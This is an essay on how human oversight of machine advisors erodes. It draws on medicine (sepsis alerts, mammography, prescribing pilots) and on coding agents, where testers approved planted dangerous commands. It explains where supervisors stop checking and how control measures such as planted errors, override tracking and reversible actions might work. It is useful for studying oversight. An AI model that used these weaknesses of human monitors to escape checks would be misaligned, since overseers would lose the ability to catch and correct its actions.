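Doctors who keep their skills may still stop using them to check a machine that is nearly always right. Some of this is sensible, because checking takes time and nobody gains from checking a correct output. But people also check less than they should, partly because attention fades when nothing goes wrong and partly because managers may plan the work as if the machine were always right.

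### When a check pays

A check is worth making if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the machine's error rate, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss avoided by catching one, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and each error it catches saves 50 minutes of later work. Checking then pays only if:

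p > 1 / (0.8 × 50) = 2.5%

Suppose a check takes one minute and saves 40 minutes whenever the machine is wrong. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves four minutes on average. If an improved version is wrong only 1% of the time, each check saves an average of 24 seconds, which is less than the minute it takes, so a doctor who stops checking makes better use of the time. That doctor gives the machine's output exactly as much weight as its record warrants, so this is not automation bias.

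The answer depends heavily on how bad an error is. If a missed cancer is a hundred times as bad as the error in this example, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.025%, or one case in 4,000. No doctor could learn from experience whether a machine is that accurate. Even a machine that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting 100 cases in a row right.

Checking also takes the doctor's time, while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error. A doctor who considers only the consequences for himself or herself will therefore stop checking sooner than is good for the patient, even if the doctor knows roughly how often the machine is wrong.

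Checking can also do harm if it leads a doctor to reject a correct output. Suppose this happens in 2% of checks on correct outputs, and each mistaken rejection wastes 20 minutes. The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile then rises from 2.5% to about 3.5%.

An average error rate can hide the cases that most need a check. A machine that is wrong in 0.5% of 950 ordinary cases and 10.5% of 50 unusual ones has an overall error rate of 1%. At that rate, checking looks like a waste of time, but each check of an unusual case saves more than four minutes on average. The best policy is to check only the unusual cases, provided the doctor can tell which ones they are.

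### A thousand cases

An invented example shows what happens to patients as a machine improves and people check it less. Each row covers 1,000 cases.

| | Machine's errors | Share that people catch | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine, careful checking | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Improved machine, weak checking | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Improved machine in conditions it handles badly, weak checking | 100 | 30% | 70 |

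Patients are safer with the improved machine even though people catch a much smaller share of its errors. If people had kept catching 80%, only 2 errors would have reached patients instead of 7. But a hospital that has just seen its errors fall from 20 to 7 has little reason to look for the 5 that better checking would have caught.

The danger comes when conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating patients unlike those in the machine's training data. If the error rate returns to 10% while people still catch only 30% of errors, 70 errors per 1,000 cases reach patients, more than three times as many as with the early machine. At that catch rate, more errors reach patients than with the early machine once the error rate passes about 2.9%.

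The improved machine could still be the better choice over the long run, because it lets fewer errors through in total as long as the bad conditions affect less than about a fifth of cases. However, those errors would come in clusters and might fall mainly on one group of patients.

The clusters get worse the longer people take to start checking properly again. If they noticed the change at once and went back to catching 80% of errors, only 20 errors would get through.

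### Why attention fades

Factories and aircraft had this problem long before hospitals did. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described operators in industrial plants who no longer controlled the process but had to watch the automatic controls and step in if something went wrong. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings was a classic way to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, Sánchez writes that doctors can countersign a machine's recommendation without examining it.

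In breast screening, software would very rarely miss a cancer that a radiologist could catch. Roughly 5 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, so if the software missed one in ten of those cancers, a radiologist checking its "normal" results would see one miss in about 2,000 women. Experiments that include many more cancers may therefore make radiologists look more alert than they are at work.

Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. To see how hard this is, suppose a machine is right in 99% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

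machine wrong, doctor right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% of cases

machine right, doctor wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of cases

When the doctor and the machine disagree, the doctor is right only about one time in 12. A doctor with no other information should therefore side with the machine every time, which makes the check useless. The check helps only if the doctor has some way to recognize when the machine is wrong, such as a fact about the patient that the machine doesn't have.

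Some of the operators Bainbridge described stayed active. At one automated plant, they switched the process back to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that the problems Bainbridge described remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies and on experience in industry. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested part of it with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges and corrected faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between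 low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, reported more detailed numbers from 24 people who did the same kind of task. The gauges developed 16 faults every 10 minutes. The program caught 14 of them (87.5%) at its high setting and 9 (56.25%) at its low setting. By the fifth 10-minute block, people whose program switched between the two settings were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose program stayed at one setting still caught few.

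The checking rule does not explain this gap, because the average number of missed faults was the same in both groups. The rule also predicts that people with the constantly poor program, which missed 7 faults every 10 minutes, would check more than people with the constantly good one, which missed 2. The researchers found no significant difference, though with so few participants they could have overlooked a moderate one. Still, people seem to have responded more to changes in the program's reliability than to its level.

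Near the end of the 1992 experiment, the researchers shut the program off for 20 minutes. People whose program had kept the same level of reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people whose program had varied in reliability.

The two experiments also suggest a limit to complacency. In 1993, when watching the gauges was the only task, people were very efficient at catching faults the program missed, whether or not its reliability varied. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. Doctors, however, usually have other things to attend to, and a diagnosis is much harder to check than a gauge.

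### Schedules and lawsuits

Managers can make checking harder without meaning to. Parasuraman and Riley called it "abuse" when designers and managers introduce automation without considering its effects on human performance. Workers are then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

Heart ultrasound may be heading in this direction. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) report that AI has shortened examinations in some studies, which has led people to expect departments to see more patients. There is little evidence from the NHS that they can. Many centers whose machines already measure automatically still book 45 to 60 minutes per patient. When the images are poor, staff have to correct the AI's measurements more often and the work takes longer.

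A manager might cut a 45-minute appointment to 35 minutes because AI saves ten minutes when the image is clear. When the image is blurred, the operator needs those ten minutes back, but the next patient is already waiting. This raises c, the burden of a check. If a minute of checking now does as much damage to the day's work as three minutes did before, checking is worthwhile only when the machine is wrong more than 7.5% of the time, instead of 2.5%. Bennett and colleagues do not describe any department that has cut appointments like this, but they warn against assuming gains that nobody has demonstrated.

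The law gives doctors mixed incentives. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary care, and Sánchez explains that there is no settled custom yet for using AI. A doctor may therefore be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, as the builders of early diagnostic programs feared.

Fear of blame could make doctors check more, but a doctor who checks and disagrees must decide whether to overrule a machine that is usually right. If the doctor overrules it and the machine was right, the record of that decision becomes evidence against the doctor. Doctors might also order extra tests to protect themselves, although nobody has tested whether they do. The opinion article that reported the first English negligence claims involving AI says doctors should write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that "the system produced it" should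 not count as a reason. This would discourage automatic agreement, but it would also make each check take longer.

### How a failing sepsis model went unnoticed

Careful doctors can also miss a machine's failure because each of them sees too few cases. Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. In the independent evaluation described earlier, published in 2021, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63, which means it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and a perfect model 100%.

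These percentages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

Anyone with the whole table can see how many cases the model missed, but a doctor on the ward sees only a few of the patients in it. Suppose each doctor treats ten patients with sepsis in a year. For about one doctor in five, the model would by chance flag at least five of the ten, and those doctors might think it fairly good.

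Doctors would also have trouble counting the cases the model missed. A doctor who recognizes sepsis without an alert treats the patient and has no particular reason to record that the alert never came. The alerts could also mislead doctors. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the original model used antibiotics to make its predictions, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treating an infection. The doctor might then take the alert as confirmation.

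The 159 false alarms were much easier to notice. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a machine, often because its designers did not allow for how rare the condition is. So doctors could have good reason to ignore this model's alerts and still not know about the 44 patients it never flagged.

A hospital can measure the model's accuracy by comparing all the alerts with all the hospital's sepsis cases, which individual doctors can't do. It can't rely on another hospital's result, because the original model's AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

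Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The new version did better than the original at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. It also warned of many cases before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for infection. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were right. They also had to leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed in the first hour before a blood count was available.

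To catch 60% of cases, the alarm had to be set at a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few.

In August 2025, four years after the damaging evaluation, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original version, while 95 used the new one. The original performed worse in some places than in others, and some of those hospitals may have had good local results. But many health systems install such tools without testing them on their own patients, so others may not know how well it works for them.

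A program can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still make errors that a doctor can't see by looking at one patient's score. Sánchez describes an audit of a program that chose patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients who are equally ill, it selected too few of them. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

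### What might keep people checking

Doctors and researchers have proposed several remedies, which act on different parts of the process. The evidence for most of them is thin.

**Judging before seeing the output.** A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer cannot anchor on it at first. This should raise d, the chance of catching an error, but the doctor may still defer to the machine afterward. In the skin disease experiment, physicians recorded their own answers first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the machine was wrong.

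The stronger argument for recording a first judgment is that it lets a hospital count how often doctors change their minds and whether they were right to. But the doctor has to do the whole job unaided every time, which uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. Sánchez recommends the practice for training but notes that nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnosis.

**Planted test errors.** A hospital could plant known errors in the machine's output, see whether doctors catch them, and reveal them before they affect any patient. Doctors would then encounter errors more often, and this is also the most direct way to measure d. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, a doctor has to handle 5,000 real cases to see 50 errors, but a hospital can plant 50 in a few months. If the doctor catches 15 of them, the true catch rate is probably between about 17% and 43%, which is precise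 enough to tell weak checking from strong.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study Bainbridge cites, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Doctors who are told of each planted error straight away would at least know that the machine's real error rate was lower. The flight simulations offer some support for planting errors, since people checked better when the machine's reliability varied. But the mammography experiments that used deliberate errors measured only how readers failed, so a trial still needs to test whether encountering such errors makes people better checkers afterward.

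**Scheduled work without AI.** Practice maintains the skill that a check depends on. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. In the 1992 flight simulation, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control after 10 minutes of automation, but that is far too short to test for lost skill. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies are more relevant, but they disagree, and neither compared doctors who had scheduled time without AI with doctors who had none.

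Sánchez suggests that departments should at least measure unaided performance regularly, but notes that nobody knows how often they should do so or how large a change they could detect. In colonoscopy, a department would need roughly 800 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from about 28% to 22%. A large department could manage this, but an individual doctor could lose a good deal of skill before doing enough examinations to confirm the loss. Patients examined without AI would also miss any benefit it provides.

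**Explanations.** An explanation should make a check quicker and more likely to succeed, so it affects both c and d. This works best if it points to something the doctor can verify, like a spot on an X-ray or a passage in a cited source, but many explanations do not. Common methods produce a colored map of the image or a list of influential factors after the program has made its prediction. Sánchez cites a critique that found these methods only approximate what the program did, can give different results after small changes in the input, and can contradict each other about the same prediction. A persuasive but unreliable explanation may raise doctors' trust without helping them recognize errors.

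Bainbridge's more demanding solution was that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Simple scoring formulas meet this standard, unlike large language models. Hospitals would probably lose some accuracy by insisting on this standard, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many extra errors doctors would then catch.

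**Training.** Teaching doctors about a machine's weaknesses should help them estimate p and choose which cases to check. It did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial, and the trial did not establish how much it helps. Practice may matter more than instruction. Bainbridge argued that people understand and remember little of what they are taught about a process in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises. By the same argument, operators of the best automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely get to practice on a real failure.

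**Monitoring override rates.** Counting how often doctors reject the machine's output might reveal that something has changed, though it does not make anyone check better. Assuming doctors never reject a correct output, the invented thousand cases show how to interpret the override rate.

| | Machine's errors | Share caught | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine, careful checking | 100 | 80% | 8% |
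| Improved machine, careful checking | 10 | 80% | 0.8% |
| Improved machine, weak checking | 10 | 30% | 0.3% |
| Improved machine in bad conditions, weak checking | 100 | 30% | 3% |

Most of the fall in the override rate from 8% to 0.3% comes from the better machine, not from weaker checking. A sudden rise is more informative, because a jump from 0.3% to 3% means that even weak checkers have noticed something wrong. A hospital that tracks the rate could investigate before any single doctor sees the pattern. In practice, doctors also reject correct outputs, and a high rate may just mean that they are tired of false alarms. Sánchez therefore suggests using override rates only alongside audits of cases, and regards them as a subject for research, not an established measure of safety.

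None of these remedies would have been enough to expose the original sepsis model's main failure, which was giving no alert for some patients who had sepsis, because doctors cannot override an alert that never appears. To find such failures, hospitals need to test the machine on their own patients before using it, then keep comparing its output with patients' outcomes. Software can do part of this monitoring, for example by raising an alarm when incoming patients or scans start to differ from earlier ones. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should "fail obviously" instead of hiding a developing fault until it was beyond control, but a patient the sepsis model missed looked the same on the screen as a healthy one.

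### Changing the job instead

A hospital can also stop depending on people to watch a machine that is nearly always right, most drastically by dropping the human check. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI system that checks people with diabetes for retinal damage and gives a result without a specialist looking at the images. Among 900 people, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met targets set in advance with the US regulator. The system misses about one case in eight, and no specialist is there to catch the miss. But nobody thinks a specialist has looked, so patients and doctors can plan for the known error rate, for example by repeating the test.

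The Swedish mammography trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) kept radiologists but changed how they divided their time. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every exam, the second as a check on the first. The second reading almost always confirms the first, because screening finds no cancer in about 995 of every 1,000 women. MASAI used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each exam. Exams the AI scored as high risk went to two radiologists, and most of the others went to one, who also had the AI's help.

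Radiologists here apply the checking rule case by case. They use the risk score as a rough guide to where a second reading is most likely to reveal something, and they concentrate their effort there. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading by two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
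| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so the great majority of women had a single human reader. Detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), which is unlikely to be chance. An analysis of the first 80,033 women found a false-alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups.

The cancers that appeared between screenings are the most important test of whether less human reading is safe. If single readers had been missing dangerous tumors because the AI gave a low score, more women should have come back with symptoms before their next appointment, but slightly fewer did. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result met the trial's preset limit for judging AI-supported reading no worse than the standard method, but did not show that it was better. Fewer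 of these cancers were invasive in the AI-supported group (75 against 89), and fewer had grown to a larger size (38 against 48).

MASAI tested one AI system in one national program. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman, so finding some of the extra cancers may have been of little benefit. Redesign also does not remove the danger in the third row of the thousand cases. If a change of equipment made the AI give low scores to women with cancer, they would lose their second reader when they needed one. The radiologists reading those exams would find this hard to notice, so the screening program would have to track the cancers that appear between screenings, which can take a year or more to show up.

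## What this history predicts for human oversight of AI advisors

The history of diagnostic machines suggests five predictions about people who supervise AI advisors, in medicine and elsewhere. Any of them could be wrong, so the table lists a result that would count against each one.

| Prediction | Basis in medicine | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use spreads with payment and convenience, ahead of evidence | CAD for mammograms became routine before anyone had shown that it helped in practice | The date when half of eligible users have adopted a tool, and the date of the first independent results | Easy, well-funded tools stay rare until good results appear |
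| Override rates fall as users gain experience, faster than the machine's error rate does | Doctors often left a computer's wrong electrocardiogram readings uncorrected | The share of planted errors that the same people catch over time | They keep catching the same share |
| Unaided skill falls first where practice stops, and may never form in trainees | Accountants forgot routine tasks after a decade of automation, though results from colonoscopy are mixed | Regular tests without the machine | After several years, people who stopped practicing do as well as those who kept it up |
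| Formal approval outlasts the real check | Doctors can countersign a recommendation without examining it | The share of decisions people sign off, next to the share of planted errors they catch | Organizations repair or drop the approval soon after people stop catching errors |
| Users rarely withdraw an established tool after poor results | Facilities kept CAD, and hospitals kept the first Epic sepsis model | The share of users who stop within two years of a poor independent evaluation | Most of them stop |

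The last prediction may be less certain than it looks. CAD is well known because it lasted, and tools that hospitals quietly dropped after a bad year leave few records. A fair test would list every AI advisor that did badly in an independent evaluation and count how many users gave each one up.

A better machine makes fewer errors for people to reject, so a falling override rate is a sign of weaker checking only when it falls proportionally more than the machine's error rate.

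### Programmers who stop approving every step

Some of the most detailed data on how supervision changes come from programmers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and take actions such as running commands or deleting files. A coding agent acts as an advisor when it stops to ask permission for an action.

Programmers adopted these agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. This fits the prediction that convenient tools spread fast. It is a weak test of whether they spread ahead of evidence, because programmers can often run the code to see whether it works, and most doctors get less feedback than that on a diagnosis.

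Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

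A single shift in method could explain both changes. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt, but users who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. Anthropic interprets the figures this way, and other evidence also suggests that programmers redirect their attention rather than simply withdraw it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected only 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A plan is a good place to intervene, because the user knows what the software is for and one correction can prevent many bad steps.

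*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers begin overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the work. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) put certain directories and commands off limits in advance. Such limits still work when the programmer is tired or away.

However, more interruptions don't necessarily mean more vigilance. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had what they needed. An interruption also can't undo a command that has already deleted a file. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

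A planted error is a better test of whether people are checking. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester faced one planted command, so improvement in the machine can't explain the difference.

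This is good evidence that people check less as routine requests pile up, but the 13.6% may be too low for real work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic has an interest in the result too, since it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check.

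Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found a similar gap without planting anything. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss harm done by those actions, because a command can expose a password and leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than others did. Perhaps they used agents more, but knowing about failures did not make them careful.

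The coding data count against the prediction that formal approval will outlast real checking, because users and Anthropic both began to drop formal approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most of its plans. No law had to change for this to happen. But a prescription normally needs a licensed prescriber, so a doctor may have to keep signing long after they have mostly stopped checking. The prediction probably holds only where a law, a contract or fear of a lawsuit keeps the signature in place.

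### A year with treatment-planning software

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues followed a North American hospital system through its first 12 months of using AI software that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. They observed and interviewed 42 people, including oncologists, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (the specialists who work out how to aim the radiation).

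With the software, planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, but staff explored fewer alternatives. One dosimetrist, who had normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing what the software produced. No errors followed, and an administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

The question was reasonable, because if the software's first plan is as good as the best of four handmade ones, making the other three wastes time. The risk is that staff also skip them when the software is likely to be wrong. A senior oncologist ignored the software's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy and planned by hand, but some less experienced staff trusted the software even in complex cases. The staff least able to plan by hand were therefore also the worst at judging when they needed to.

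By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of people to make a plan without the software during a workshop, those people took longer than they used to. This fits the prediction about skill, but it is weak evidence because the exercise was informal and most of the rest comes from self-reports, in a study where the researchers repeatedly asked people how AI was changing them. Partway through, the researchers also added a display of what colleagues had done with earlier plans and why, so they were not simply observing people work with AI.

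A few staff invented their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's output before seeing it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. Neither remedy takes much time. Someone who makes ten plans a week and does one by hand gives up only a tenth of the time the software saves, provided they still work as fast by hand as they did before the software.

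In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% (11 of 21 people) in the first survey to 95.7% (22 of 23) in the last. All three groups were tiny (the second had 36 people), the participants were volunteers who reported their own usage, and people joined and left between surveys.

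The study also included four math problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest, where people's belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. People that overconfident are poorly placed to supervise AI. But accuracy would fall on harder problems even without AI, and the study had no group that worked without it. The percentages also seem to have different denominators, since those for the first three problems match groups of 21 people and the one for the hardest matches a group of 23. The study shows fast adoption among a few academics but provides almost no evidence on whether AI weakened their skills.

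Never-skilling matters most for trainees, and there is little time left to study it properly. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. These figures don't show whether AI harms trainees. To find out, researchers would have to compare these trainees with others who learned without AI, who are becoming hard to find.

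### Why medicine's past may be a poor guide

Most of the machines that doctors resisted did one job, while a modern AI advisor can discuss a rash, a contract and a failing program, and gives reasons for its conclusions. Physicians surveyed in 1981 wanted a computer that could explain its conclusions, and a supervisor who can question an advisor may catch errors that a mammography reader looking at an unmarked image would miss. But Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than they were with no explanation.

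AI advisors also improve much faster than older machines did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When it appeared in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best AI model scored 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year. The length of task that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a system released at the end of a two-year trial could handle tasks about 11 times as long as those the tested system could handle. It may therefore be sensible to keep using an AI advisor after a poor evaluation if the developer has since replaced the model that was evaluated.

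The most serious objection is that AI may be better than its supervisor. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. GPT-4, for example, did better alone than the doctors who could consult it. If supervisors know less than the AI and have no extra information, most of their overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a falling override rate is good.

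Some of Anthropic's data could be an example of this. From August to December 2025, its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks with Claude Code doubled, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, or by 39%. Did interventions fall faster than failures? If the success rate at the start was *s*, doubling it reduces failures from 1 − *s* to 1 − 2*s*, so:

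relative fall in failures = s / (1 − s)

This equals 39% when *s* is 28%. If staff began with a success rate above 28%, failures fell by a larger percentage than interventions, so people were intervening more per failure than before. If they began below 28%, people were intervening less per failure. The comparison is crude, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the interventions cover all sessions. But a 39% fall in interventions doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

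Lost skills may not matter either. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies that found calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

### Why accuracy so far is not enough

An advisor's record applies only to the conditions in which the advisor earned it. The first Epic sepsis model did tolerably in some hospitals and worse than guessing in another. Rapid improvement makes this problem worse in one respect, because every new version changes the conditions. A doctor who has spent a year learning where an advisor goes wrong may find that the next version makes fewer mistakes but in different places. The advisor's average accuracy carries over from one version to the next better than the supervisor's knowledge of its weak points.

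The calculator comparison also has limits. A calculator is almost never wrong, so hardly anyone needs to check its arithmetic, and the student still decides what to calculate. A language model can take over that decision too. Margondai and colleagues suggest this might make AI different from earlier tools, but call it a hypothesis with weak support so far.

This doesn't mean that a person should approve everything. A supervisor who can't judge the output adds little protection, however unfamiliar the conditions are, and may do some harm by rejecting good advice or making everyone else feel safe. If the machine now performs better than its supervisors, the useful protections are those that don't require them to outperform it on each case, such as limiting what it may do, making its actions reversible, and tracking results. Programmers seem to have reached the same view. When Wu and colleagues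 asked what would make them give agents more freedom, in more than half of the responses they wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

Critics of the analogy are right that override rates can fall for good reasons. Their case is weaker when errors are planted to test supervisors. If supervisors used to refuse a dangerous command and now approve it, the machine's better average performance doesn't show that human review still works, though it may be a reason to stop depending on that review.

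### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can override the output or stop the system. The design must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

The article does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

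Knowing about a bias is much easier than resisting it, and training did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider might try to satisfy it with a warning in the instructions and an override button, even if nobody uses the button. Whether regulators would accept this is unknown.

A stronger test would be to plant errors in real overseers' routine work, see whether they catch them at their normal pace, and repeat the test a year later. Providers and hospitals have until 2027 or 2028 to find out whether overseers can do this. If overseers can't catch individual errors, the power to stop the system would still be worth having, because a hospital that tracks its patients' outcomes could use it when errors start to cluster.

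### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that phases out physicians' prior approval of an AI system's prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the system, from Nolla Health, which issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterward, and after that they check a weekly sample. The system is an AI advisor in the strict sense only for the first 100 patients, because later it acts before anyone has judged its decision.

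The plan has one clear advantage over the way hospitals have used older machines, because nobody goes on signing prescriptions indefinitely while paying less and less attention. But the number of patients reviewed is not a result, and it leaves open what a physician's review of 100 patients could establish.

Suppose the reviewers find no errors at all in *n* decisions. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this (at the usual 95% level) is about:

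3 / (n × share of errors that reviewers catch)

| Decisions without a detected error | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers catch everything | If reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.8% |

Even with a perfect record over 100 patients, one prescription in 33 could therefore be wrong if the physicians caught every error, and one in ten if they were weak checkers. Such error rates may be tolerable for acne creams but would not be for a drug that could kill someone.

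In an older and larger pilot in Utah, an AI system from Doctronic has since January 2026 renewed existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that they review the next 1,000 patients after the system renews their prescriptions. In the last stage, they check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

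Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that in its own review of 500 urgent care cases, its system had matched physicians' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Urgent care differs from prescription renewal because its patients arrive with a complaint, such as a sore throat. A patient renewing a blood pressure drug may feel fine and still have a problem that only a test or a careful question would reveal.

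The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar objection in April, writing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that nobody had consulted it. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

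The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined. It pointed to Doctronic's monthly reports and to the state's power to change or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to review how often the AI and physicians agreed and how often the system passed cases to a person. According to Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported by then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This case does not test whether users withdraw a tool after poor results, because the results so far were not clearly poor and the pilot was only a few months old.

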